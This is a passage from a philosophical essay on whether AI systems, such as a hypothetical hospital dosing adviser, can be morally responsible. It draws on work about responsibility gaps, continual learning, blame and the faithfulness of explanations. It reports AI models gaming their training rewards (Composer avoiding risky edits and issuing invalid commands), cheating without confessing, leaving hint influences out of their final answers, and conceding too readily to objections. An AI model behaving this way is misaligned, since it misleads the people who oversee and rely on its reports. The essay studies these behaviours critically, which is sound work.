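Fischer and Ravizza's other condition is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A child comes to see that her choices have effects. She accepts that when she acts in certain ways, she is a fair target for what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. She bases both beliefs on evidence, such as what happens when she breaks her brother's toy.

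Developers could easily train the adviser to say that it takes responsibility, or that it is only a tool, but a statement they chose and rewarded is not evidence for either claim. If an agent must see itself as responsible in order to be responsible, a company could also exempt its machine by training it to deny that it is an agent. People who never accept that anything is their fault are not exempt for that reason, so taking responsibility is probably not necessary. The condition still raises the worry that a mechanism could respond to reasons and yet belong to someone else.

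In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä of the University of Helsinki turn this worry into an argument against robot responsibility. They observe that critics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to build it. They therefore imagine robots that have consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect critically on their values, and argue that even these robots might not be responsible because of how they got their capacities.

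The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of two academics. Ann loves philosophy and happily works twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that she values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

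Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots then goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent does not act autonomously when it acts on values that it cannot get rid of and did not arrange to have.
3. A robot needs some built-in goal to do anything at all, including learning.
4. The robot cannot get rid of this goal, and other people chose it.
5. A robot is therefore not responsible for actions that stem from such a goal.

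They use the third premise to answer the suggestion that a learning robot could outgrow its programming. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a reward that its designers have defined. It may learn things they never expected, but always in pursuit of that reward. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) make a firmer version of the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, concluding that robots cannot be autonomous in the morally relevant sense because they are products of engineering.

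This picture fits language models imperfectly. During training, a program outside the model calculates the reward and changes the model's internal numbers. The finished model runs without that program and need not represent the reward or have it as a goal. Training leaves it with habits and preferences, which may differ from what the designers rewarded. Hakli and Mäkelä could apply their argument to these preferences instead, since the model did not choose them either.

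Human upbringing is a more serious problem for the argument. Nobody chooses to dislike pain or to care about their own children, and most people could not stop if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of influence, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say, following Mele, that values can be compelled even if no other agent installed them. Then evolution could compel values too, and a mother who robs a shop to feed her children would not be responsible. If they instead require that another agent installed the values, they have to explain why the source matters when the robot's ability to reflect is the same either way.

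Beth's case also differs from the adviser's because the brainwashers wronged her by destroying values she had worked out for herself, while the adviser had no earlier values to lose. Mele considers this difference by imagining a devil who creates a person from nothing, with values she can never give up. He thinks these values are compelled too, but the case is much less clear than Beth's. Even Beth might be responsible for some of what she does later. If a student collapses in her office and she keeps writing, it would be strange to blame only the dean, provided she can still see why the student matters more than her writing.

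Dennett asked whether an agent can still think for itself after training. This seems to me a better test than asking who installed its values, and Hakli and Mäkelä's own example supports it. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. Like the woman whose parents raised her to be a ruthless lawyer, he was presumably to blame for what he did while he held those values, because he was able to question them.

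A hospital could use Dennett's question to test the adviser. Suppose its developers had trained it to favour treatments that shorten hospital stays. A tester could show it patients for whom the quickest treatment is also the most dangerous, and see whether it sets the aim aside, and whether it does so for reasons it would also apply to new patients. Today's language models can often criticise an aim described to them, but the mercenary's doubts also changed how he lived. If the adviser agreed on Monday that safety mattered more than a short stay, but on Tuesday weighed the two exactly as before, it would have criticised its aim without being able to give it up.

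## What learning adds

An adviser that criticises an aim on Monday and follows it again on Tuesday has learned nothing from the discussion. Coleman made learning one of the two abilities a responsible computer needs, so it matters which changes count as learning. To engineers, learning is any procedure that improves a system's results with experience. Parents often mean more when they hope a child has learned a lesson.

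### One correction, worked through

Suppose a much simpler adviser calculates every dose with one formula:

dose = *w* × body weight

Engineers call an adjustable number like *w* a parameter or, confusingly in this example, a weight. It starts at 0.5 mg per kilogram, so the adviser recommends 30 mg for a patient of 60 kg. Someone later enters the correct dose, 6 mg, which makes the error 24 mg. A common learning rule moves *w* in whichever direction reduces the square of the error. For this formula, the size of the move is the error times the body weight times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.0001, the update is:

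new *w* = 0.5 − 0.0001 × 24 × 60 = 0.356

The recommended dose for the next 60 kg patient is 0.356 × 60 = 21.36 mg, still more than three times the right dose. Each further correction on the same case removes 36 percent of the remaining error, so it takes eight corrections in all to bring the error below 1 mg. A larger step would not necessarily help. With a step six times as large, the next recommendation would be −21.84 mg, because the rule has no check against negative doses.

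The update uses an error signal and the patient's body weight but not the harm, so it would have been the same if the nurse had thrown the 30 mg away. If a clerk had mistyped the correct dose as 54 mg, the error would have been −24, and the rule would have raised the next recommendation to 38.64 mg. The rule also makes the same change whether the adviser overlooked a blood test or assumed the wrong drug. And because every patient shares the same *w*, a 60 kg patient who needs 30 mg will now get too little.

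Language models learn in a similar way, but they have billions of adjustable numbers. Their error signals come from predicting the next word and, later, from rewards for whole answers.

The formula does not rule out that a learning machine could understand harm. When people learn, connections between their neurons change, and no single change contains an understanding of anyone's pain. Any such understanding belongs to the whole system that the changes produce. The simple adviser has only one number, which leaves no room for that understanding, but a language model might have room for it. We can find out by examining what the model can do after a correction.

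### How a language model changes

| Way of changing | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights, over a huge body of text | As long as that version is in use |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights, using a smaller set of examples or feedback | As long as that version is in use |
| Correction in a conversation | The text that the model is working from | Until the conversation ends or the correction drops out of that text |
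| Stored memory | Notes kept outside the model | Until someone changes or deletes them, though they help only when the system retrieves them |

Companies usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a released model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. The article compares models that rely on stored notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. If the nurse tells the adviser that a blood test rules out the higher dose, the adviser may answer correctly for the rest of that conversation and then repeat the mistake with the next patient.

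Developers could instead keep updating the weights, but new learning tends to overwrite old learning, as it did for the patient who needed 30 mg. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting". Google has proposed two designs that might reduce it. Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen model and updates the module when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google had not tested whether the system could learn new skills in realistic settings.

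Stored notes avoid this kind of forgetting, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents with access to their own history still repeat the same errors, because retrieving old text does not guarantee better behaviour. As the store grows, a useful note can also rank so low in the search results that the system never finds it. To help, a note about the blood test would have to remain in the store, be retrieved at the right moment and improve the recommendation.

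The most direct comparison is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods, mostly on one small open model. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised performance on finance questions by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Another, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier answers, preserved old skills best but did poorly when facts in Wikipedia changed. Even its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts better but did poorly when the rewards were noisy. No method did well in every setting, though larger models might give different results.

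Some companies already retrain models on data from their use. One such model is Composer, which writes software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. Freezing a model's weights after training is therefore a common practice, not a fixed limit of language models. But continuing to learn over a long period of use is harder, and *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists doing so at scale, without full retraining, among the central open problems.

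### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a machine changes after it leaves the factory, its makers may not know what it will do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some of the resulting harms leave nobody who can justly take the blame. He started from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary products. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no way to expect or control that. In both cases responsibility goes with control. His argument continues roughly as follows:

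1. People are responsible for something only if they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to what it encounters.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does in that case.
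5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be harms for which traditional ideas of responsibility identify nobody.

One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to learn, so its designers cannot remove them all in advance.

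The second premise does not fit a model with frozen weights, which follows the same rules the whole time it is in use on the ward. Its developers still cannot predict every answer, because they cannot read those rules from its billions of weights. Matthias made this point too, calling neural networks "black boxes" whose contents people can only infer from their behaviour. Interpretability research has since made those contents only slightly easier to read. Most of today's models, then, are unpredictable more because they are opaque than because they learn during use.

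The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker. Matthias dismissed statistical predictions in a footnote because they cannot guarantee that a machine will not err. But people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. Suppose tests show that the adviser overdoses one patient in 1,000, and the hospital plans to use it for 20,000 patients a year. Everyone involved can expect about twenty overdoses a year, even though nobody can say which patients will be harmed. Knowing this is enough to make it negligent to leave out a dose limit.

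His own medical example shows how much control designers can keep. A program looks for cancer cells in biopsy samples, and its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They cannot predict which healthy patients will get one, but they decided which kind of error would be more common. Others can ask whether that was a good decision.

A designer also needs to know how severe a system's errors can be, not just how often they occur. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) point out in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to be nearly right nearly all the time, but the guarantee does not limit how disastrous the rare failures are. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is the same whether the failure is an overdose of 1 mg or 24 mg.

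### If no person is responsible, is the machine?

Even if Matthias is right that no person is responsible for the overdose, it doesn't follow that the adviser is, because there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. Another of his examples suggests this. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where a sandstorm has reduced visibility and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society collectively bears the loss.

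He does write that some errors "must be attributed to the machine itself", and that designers gradually transfer control to it. Neither claim implies that the machine is morally responsible. In his first premise, control means knowing the facts and choosing freely. A learning machine may gain only the kind of control that a thermostat has over room temperature. When a parked lorry's brakes fail, the driver loses control of it, but the lorry does not gain any. Whether a machine is responsible depends on its own capacities, regardless of how much control people have lost.

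Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If the harm traces back to people, they are responsible. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, there was never anyone to blame and the demand for a culprit is mistaken.

This is logically sound, but it doesn't explain why these cases trouble people more than a landslide does. A patient could reproach a doctor who gave the blood test too little weight, but may have nobody to reproach when the adviser makes the same mistake. Losing the ability to reproach someone is a reason to want morally responsible computers, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

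Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail the other, and may carry the burden of that choice for years. Letting a machine decide could spare the doctor some of that burden. Danaher limits the argument to certain cases, and the overdose is not one of them. The adviser did not have to sacrifice one patient for another, because 6 mg was the right dose.

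### Responsibility for releasing the machine

The main reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for releasing something unpredictable. Larry May made this point with a comparison to people who get drunk. A drunk driver who loses control of the car still chose to drink and drive. In the same way, a company chooses to sell a computer adviser whose recommendations it cannot foresee, and a hospital chooses how far to rely on it.

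Matthias considered this in a footnote. He allowed that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he called that "a different point" and said there might not have been a safer system to sell. Selling a lift does differ from making someone wait, but people blame a drunk driver who kills someone for the death as well as for the drinking, because death is the sort of harm that makes drunk driving wrong. Likewise, an overdose is the sort of harm that makes it reckless to release an untested dosing adviser.

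Marino and Tamburrini deny that every kind of responsibility requires control, since parents, pet owners and factory owners sometimes have to answer for damage they did not control. For producers, they cite the principle *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda*, which means that whoever benefits from something must also bear its burdens. This principle could settle who compensates the patient. But they accept that a lack of control may leave nobody morally to blame, and they address this only by turning from blame to liability. A defender of moral responsibility still has to show that somebody acted wrongly.

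Training on live feedback gives people more chances to act wrongly and to correct problems. Jackson and colleagues report two habits that they had not intended Composer to learn. At first they discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The developers began counting invalid commands as failures and, after noticing the drop in edits, changed the reward. They had not predicted either habit, as Matthias would expect, but they could watch for bad habits and correct them. A company that trained a dosing adviser this way without monitoring it would be at fault, not just unlucky, if the adviser learned harmful habits.

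The reply works less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose the company tested the adviser thoroughly and published its error rate, the hospital limited the dose, and patients did better overall than with doctors alone. The adviser then recommends 9 mg, which is below the limit, to a patient who needed 3 mg. Possibly nobody is to blame, as when a well-tested medicine has a rare side effect. So there can be a responsibility gap, but a much smaller one than Matthias suggested, and it shrinks as we ask for more care before release.

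### Being adjusted and learning a lesson

In these remaining cases, Coleman could say that the adviser is responsible because it can learn from its mistake. But not every improvement after a mistake is the relevant kind of learning.

A thermostat may read two degrees too high until a technician turns a screw. The heating then works properly, but nobody thinks the thermostat has learned anything. The change in *w* from 0.5 to 0.356 was much like turning the screw, except that it happened automatically.

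Dogs learn, but a dog scolded for taking food from the table may stop doing it only when someone is in the room. It has then learned when it will be scolded, and perhaps nothing about whose food it is.

A child who breaks her brother's toy can understand a reproach. If her father explains that her brother is crying because he loved the toy, she can see that hiding it would have upset him too, although nobody has punished her for hiding things. She can also dispute the reproach by saying that the toy was already broken or that her brother told her to throw it. A learner who understands a correction can tell when it is wrong, which the simple adviser could not do when the clerk typed 54.

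Composer's habit of asking questions was more like the dog's. The developers wanted fewer bad edits, but the model learned to make fewer edits overall. People sometimes learn the wrong lesson too. A surgeon might avoid complaints by turning away difficult patients, but we can criticise the surgeon, who knows what the complaints were about.

Within a conversation, a language model can do some of what the child does. Suppose the nurse explains that the blood test shows poor kidney function, so the drug will build up in the patient's body. The adviser can lower the dose, warn about a second drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, and object if the test result belongs to someone else. This is much closer to understanding a correction than anything in the update to *w*. But unless someone saves the explanation, it is lost when the conversation ends. The effects of retraining last longer,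 but a reward carries little information, as Turing noted, and leaves out the nurse's reasons.

A stored note that includes the reason could help with this. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing an agent that has its memory with the same agent after a reset. A hospital could run this comparison on two groups of new patients. One group would have poor kidney function, described in different words from the first case. The other would share the first patient's age and weight but have healthy kidneys. If the note led the adviser to recommend lower doses only for the patients with poor kidney function, the adviser would have learned the medical reason and not just the superficial details of the case.

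The adviser might still not have grasped that it injured someone, since the same note would be just as useful if the nurse had caught the mistake in time. Stronger evidence that it understood would be if it now checked more carefully where a mistake could be serious than where it would be trivial, or if it warned the next nurse about its earlier error without being prompted.

However, people can be to blame for an act even if they learn nothing from it afterwards. In *Memento*, Leonard forgets events within minutes, but he knowingly leaves himself a false clue that will lead him to kill a man. He is to blame because he understands what he is doing while he does it. An adviser with frozen weights could likewise be responsible for a recommendation if it understood enough when it made it. Its earlier learning would then matter mainly because it had made the adviser competent. Learning after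 the act matters more for accountability, because someone who reproaches a wrongdoer usually wants the reproach to have a lasting effect.

### Which adviser erred, and which one learned?

With Leonard, it is at least clear whom to blame. But if one model serves forty wards, the thing that learns from a mistake may not be the thing that made it.

Suppose developers update the adviser as often as they update Composer. At nine in the morning, version A recommends 30 mg. The company combines the record of that conversation with thousands of others, adjusts the weights and tests the result. By two in the afternoon, version B has replaced version A on every ward. Version A made the mistake but never changed. The adjusted weights belong to version B, which never advised on this patient, and the overdose had only a tiny influence on them. Cursor, the company behind Composer, reported an even shorter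 cycle with an earlier model, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

One candidate for the responsible party is the copy that recommended the dose and heard the nurse's doubts, but it stopped running when the conversation ended. Another is version A as a whole, since all its copies tended to recommend high doses, but nothing anyone says to it now will change its weights.

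The best candidate for Coleman is the product over time, including its successive versions and any notes they share. It made the mistake through version A and improved through version B, much as a hospital can learn from an accident after the staff involved have left. But the versions count as one product mainly because of the company, which chooses the data, defines the reward and decides whether version B goes into use. The company could even replace the model with a competitor's and keep the same product name, and then nothing that had made the mistake would remain. The company then starts to look like the responsible party, with the model as one of its parts.

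The philosopher John Locke connected responsibility for a past act with being conscious of having done it. Version B could read the record of the overdose, but a new nurse can also read about a predecessor's mistake, and nobody expects the new nurse to feel guilty. After a small update, though, version B inherits nearly all of its weights from version A, so the change is plausibly more like a night's sleep than a change of staff. This comparison is much less plausible when the company trains a new model from scratch, and there is no obvious line between the two cases.

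Sharing memory between copies creates a similar difficulty. If all forty wards use the same notes, a correction on one ward can prevent overdoses on the other thirty-nine. The copies on those wards have nothing to apologise for, because they learned from a mistake they did not make, as doctors do when they read incident reports.

Liu told Transformer that when several learning systems run side by side and something goes wrong, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". The same difficulty can arise even inside one copy. In a design like Titans, part of the system changes during use and part stays the same, so a hospital might have to find out whether the overdose came from the original training or from something the memory module learned last week.

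A design that made the learner easier to identify would probably store what it learned in notes. Models still usually store what they learn in their weights, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the alternatives outside the model as explicit and editable. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that people can inspect such records and in principle reverse a change, whereas an edit to the weights leaves no trace of what it overwrote. Dated notes about particular cases could therefore serve as a continuously running adviser's permanent record. The hospital could then show the injured patient exactly what had changed because of her, although anyone able to edit the notes could also delete the one about her.

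An adviser that kept learning would also be harder to test. Developers usually freeze a model, evaluate it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this practice with learning in use, which can make a model drift away from the one they evaluated. A hospital that wanted an adviser able to learn from its own experience would have to use a system that its earlier safety tests no longer fully described, and the people who chose it would be responsible for taking that risk.

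## What communication adds

A stored note about the blood test could prevent the next overdose without anyone telling the injured patient what went wrong. She probably wants more than a lower error rate. She may want to know what happened and, if it should not have happened, to hear someone admit that. Communication skills, Coleman's second requirement, would let a computer take part in that exchange. Several philosophers think this ability is much of what makes someone responsible.

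### Blame as a message to someone

Watson called resentment and the other reactive attitudes "incipient forms of communication". Russell (2017), in *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, explains that Watson did so because he thought expressing resentment has a point only if the other person can understand it.

McKenna (2019) turns this idea into a three-stage model in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*. In the example, Daphne hears her friend Leslie make what she takes to be a racist remark about Hispanic people. The remark is Leslie's "moral contribution". Daphne would normally invite Leslie to lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs, but this time she doesn't, and this snub is her "moral address". Leslie can then give a "moral account" by apologising, offering an excuse or defying Daphne. Punishment, if any, comes later, because it responds to the account as well as to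 the original act.

The recommendation of 30 mg, the nurse's complaint and the adviser's reply seem to fit these stages. But in McKenna's model, an act opens a moral conversation because it shows how the agent regards other people. Leslie's remark seems to show contempt. An overdose could show carelessness about the patient, but only if the adviser was capable of caring about her.

The model also requires an agent to understand the significance of its own acts, as well as being able to reply. Russell compares a responsible agent with a competent speaker, who has to understand how listeners will take her words. An agent that could never see why others hold people responsible would lack this understanding. Suppose the adviser correctly warned a doctor about a dose, and the doctor ignored the warning and injured a patient. To meet this condition, the adviser would have to recognise that the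 doctor had wronged the patient, not just record another bad outcome.

Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the general argument from communication. In outline:

1. A morally responsible agent is eligible for blame.
2. Blame is a message addressed to the wrongdoer.
3. Someone is eligible to receive such a message only if they are able to respond in the way it seeks.
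4. Blame seeks a sincere acknowledgment of fault, typically guilt that the wrongdoer expresses through apology and amends.
5. A responsible agent must therefore be able to feel guilt, which requires appreciating the moral force of what it did.

The second premise means that nobody else can respond in the wrongdoer's place. If a mother tells her children to clean their rooms and their grandmother does it instead, the mother has not got what she demanded. Likewise, if the patient blames the adviser itself, she may welcome an apology from the hospital, but it doesn't answer her complaint against the adviser.

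The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects that people often blame others silently, and a private feeling communicates nothing. Macnamara replies that a "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the garage. This answers Scanlon's objection but not Talbert's point that people go on blaming the dead.

The fourth premise matters most for computers. Macnamara mentions in a note that someone might challenge it by claiming that blame seeks a response that requires no moral competence, but she leaves this challenge aside because nobody had yet made it in print. Coleman could make it by saying that the nurse's complaint seeks only a truthful explanation and a safeguard for the next patient, which a computer could provide without guilt.

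### An invented reply

Suppose the patient's record contained the blood test that should have ruled out the higher dose. The next morning the nurse opens the file, which includes the earlier conversation, and writes, "You told me 30 mg was right, and it has made her very ill." The adviser replies, "I recommended 30 mg when the correct dose was 6 mg. I matched her with earlier patients who needed more, and gave her blood test too little weight. I should have looked at the test again when you questioned the figure. I am sorry for what this has done to her. I will check kidney function before I recommend a high dose again."

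The adviser does something different in each sentence of its reply. It reports the error, explains its cause, concedes that the choice was wrong, apologises, and commits to doing better. If the dose had been defensible, the adviser would have justified the choice instead of conceding that it was wrong.

A language model can write a reply like this in seconds, and could do so even if the nurse had caused the overdose by misreading the screen. Good wording is therefore no evidence that the adviser is answering for anything. That evidence would have to come from how the reply connects to what the adviser did before and does afterwards.

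| Act | What would make it real | How a hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The adviser can recognise the error, and would report it even if nobody had complained. | Plant known errors in its past cases and count how many it reports. |
| Explaining | The causes it names are the ones that produced the figure. | Remove the resemblance to earlier patients and see whether the figure falls. |
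| Conceding | It gives way because the nurse has a good reason. | Object just as firmly to a correct dose and see whether it holds its ground. |
| Apologising | It treats the injury to the patient as mattering, and not only the wrong number. | See whether it asks about her condition and proposes help without prompting. |
| Committing | Its later recommendations change in the way it promised. | Give it new patients with the same problem after the conversation has ended. |

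### Reporting: OpenAI's confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to report their own misconduct. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate confession about what instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it did. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession lowers the reward for the main answer. So a model that cheats on a programming task and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

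OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20 of 100 cases and confessed in 16 of those 20 would score 4 percent, but it would have left a fifth of its violations unreported.

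The arrangement resembles confidential incident reporting, in which hospitals or airlines promise not to discipline staff who report their own mistakes. These reports are useful because staff lose nothing by making them. But people respect an admission of fault partly because the person making it risks something, and OpenAI deliberately removed that risk.

To confess, a model must also recognise that something went wrong. A model that breaks an explicit instruction can compare its output with the instruction. When the adviser recommended 30 mg, it had concluded that 30 mg was right, so it knew of no mistake to confess. Such training is therefore better suited to exposing cheating than inferential mistakes, unless the adviser later gets evidence of the correct dose.

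### Explaining: do stated reasons match the real causes?

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the process that led to the answer. To test this, they need cases where they already know what influenced a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic created such cases by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

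Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. He gave each model 498 questions without hints, then the same questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. He told the model that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with hints.

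The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, and it also depended on the hint. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 percent, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent. This pattern is worrying for a hospital, where senior colleagues' opinions and earlier recommendations appear throughout the records. If a consultant's note had swayed the adviser towards 30 mg, the adviser might still have told the nurse that similar patients had needed that dose.

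The higher overall rate does not show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that he counted acknowledgments more generously. A second method of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent instead of 69.7.

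Where a model acknowledges a hint also matters. The models in this study write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Using a cruder count of keywords, Young found signs of acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap could also have a more innocent explanation, since short answers leave out most of the reasoning and some keywords appear only because the model repeated the question. Either way, a nurse who reads only the final answer would usually not learn what had influenced it.

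Other tests give better results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do in related cases. For every model tested, the explanations removed between 11 and 36.5 percent of the predictors' errors. If a predictor were wrong about 30 cases in 100 without explanations, the best explanations would reduce that to about 19. These explanations would be informative about how the model decides, but most of the errors would remain.

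In a third kind of test, a tester asks a model what change to the input would have changed its answer. The adviser might say that it would have recommended 6 mg if the patient had been ten years older. The tester can then change her age in the record and see whether the recommended dose drops. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at this, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. But Young found that size explained only about 7 percent of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints.

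These findings are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. A model can name an effective change by knowing which facts generally matter to a question, without any special knowledge of how it reached its own answer. Larger models know more about what matters, and the counterfactual study also found that their explanations agreed better with human ones. To acknowledge a hint, a model has to mention an influence that should not have mattered. The adviser could therefore be excellent at describing good medical reasons but still often fail to admit that it had followed a bad one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so each test relies on a substitute measure with its own assumptions.

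Training does not easily remove the problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that even after fine-tuning, models struggled to mention in their explanations factors they had correctly identified as influential. So a model may have the relevant information about itself and still leave it out.

### What models and people know about themselves

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves. Models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. Asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Models may also produce a coherent but misleading account by saying what the user wants to hear or by making things up.

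The first reason is too strong. In Lindsey's experiments, a model sometimes named a concept that he had inserted into its processing, which suggests that models have some access to their internal states, although it is unreliable. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews other evidence of such access. Models can to some extent estimate what they know and predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, and a model fine-tuned to have a particular tendency can often describe it when asked. This last ability would be valuable in the adviser, because the hospital would want it to disclose a learned preference for high doses.

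But knowing one's general tendencies differs from knowing why one took a particular action. A doctor may know that she tends to prescribe cautiously and still be wrong about why she prescribed a certain dose yesterday.

People are often wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

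In these experiments, as in the tests with hints, something irrelevant influences a choice, and the person or model gives a respectable reason instead. If inaccurate explanations exempted computers from responsibility, they would exempt people too. But the human results come mostly from trivial choices, where people have few reasons to remember. A doctor deciding on a risky dose can write down her reasons beforehand and consult them later. A hospital could require the same of the adviser, and Young's results suggest that the hospital should keep the full reasoning text as well as the final answer.

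### Conceding a point for the right reason

Explaining why something happened differs from defending it. The adviser could correctly report that a consultant's note had swayed it, and the nurse could still ask whether the note was a good reason. To be answerable, an agent must also respond to that second question, either standing by its reasons or giving them up.

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes assertion as a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". As Fenoglio explains Brandom's view, someone who asserts a claim commits themselves to it. Others can ask what entitles the speaker to the claim and hold the speaker to whatever follows from it. When a doctor says that a patient needs 30 mg because her kidneys are healthy, the doctor commits herself to lowering the dose if a test shows that they aren't and, other things being equal, to treating other patients with healthy kidneys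 similarly.

This makes concessions harder to assess than they look. A system that agrees with every objection will admit all its real mistakes, but it will also abandon many correct decisions. This tendency can be strong. Among Young's hints, the professor's supposed opinion was one of those that changed the most answers, although it always pointed to a wrong answer and came with no argument. A concession to the nurse is good evidence of responsiveness to reasons only if the adviser would have disagreed with her if she had been wrong.

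Suppose a tester objects to 100 doses recommended by each of two advisers, and half of each adviser's doses are wrong. Adviser A concedes every time. Adviser B concedes on 40 of the wrong doses and 5 of the correct ones. Adviser A admits more of its mistakes, but its admissions don't help a patient tell which doses were wrong, because it concedes to every objection. Adviser B's admissions are more useful to the patient, because the dose was wrong in 40 of the 45 cases where it conceded.

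### Apologising and promising

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems, mainly from 2020 to 2023. It lists twelve components of an effective apology, based on research into human apologies, and illustrates them with a waiter, Taylor, who is distracted by a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. Taylor says sorry, accepts the blame, describes the damage, explains the distraction and admits that it was irresponsible. Taylor then expresses regret, promises to put the phone away, offers to replace the book and asks for forgiveness. The remaining components depend on conduct as well as words. Taylor listens to the customer, shows concern, and actually replaces the book and puts the phone away.

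A language model can put any of the nine spoken components into words, but it may not be able to carry out the last component, following through. The adviser in the invented exchange cannot compensate the patient, because it owns nothing, and it can keep its promise only if the hospital or the developer has given it a way to store and use the correction. Regret raises the separate question of whether a machine must feel anything for its apology to be sincere.

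Experiments on AI apologies mostly measure their effects on users. Harland and colleagues cite early studies in which an apology helped repair trust after a robot made a mistake. In one study, though, an apology restored a robot's likeability but did much less to restore people's opinion of its intelligence.

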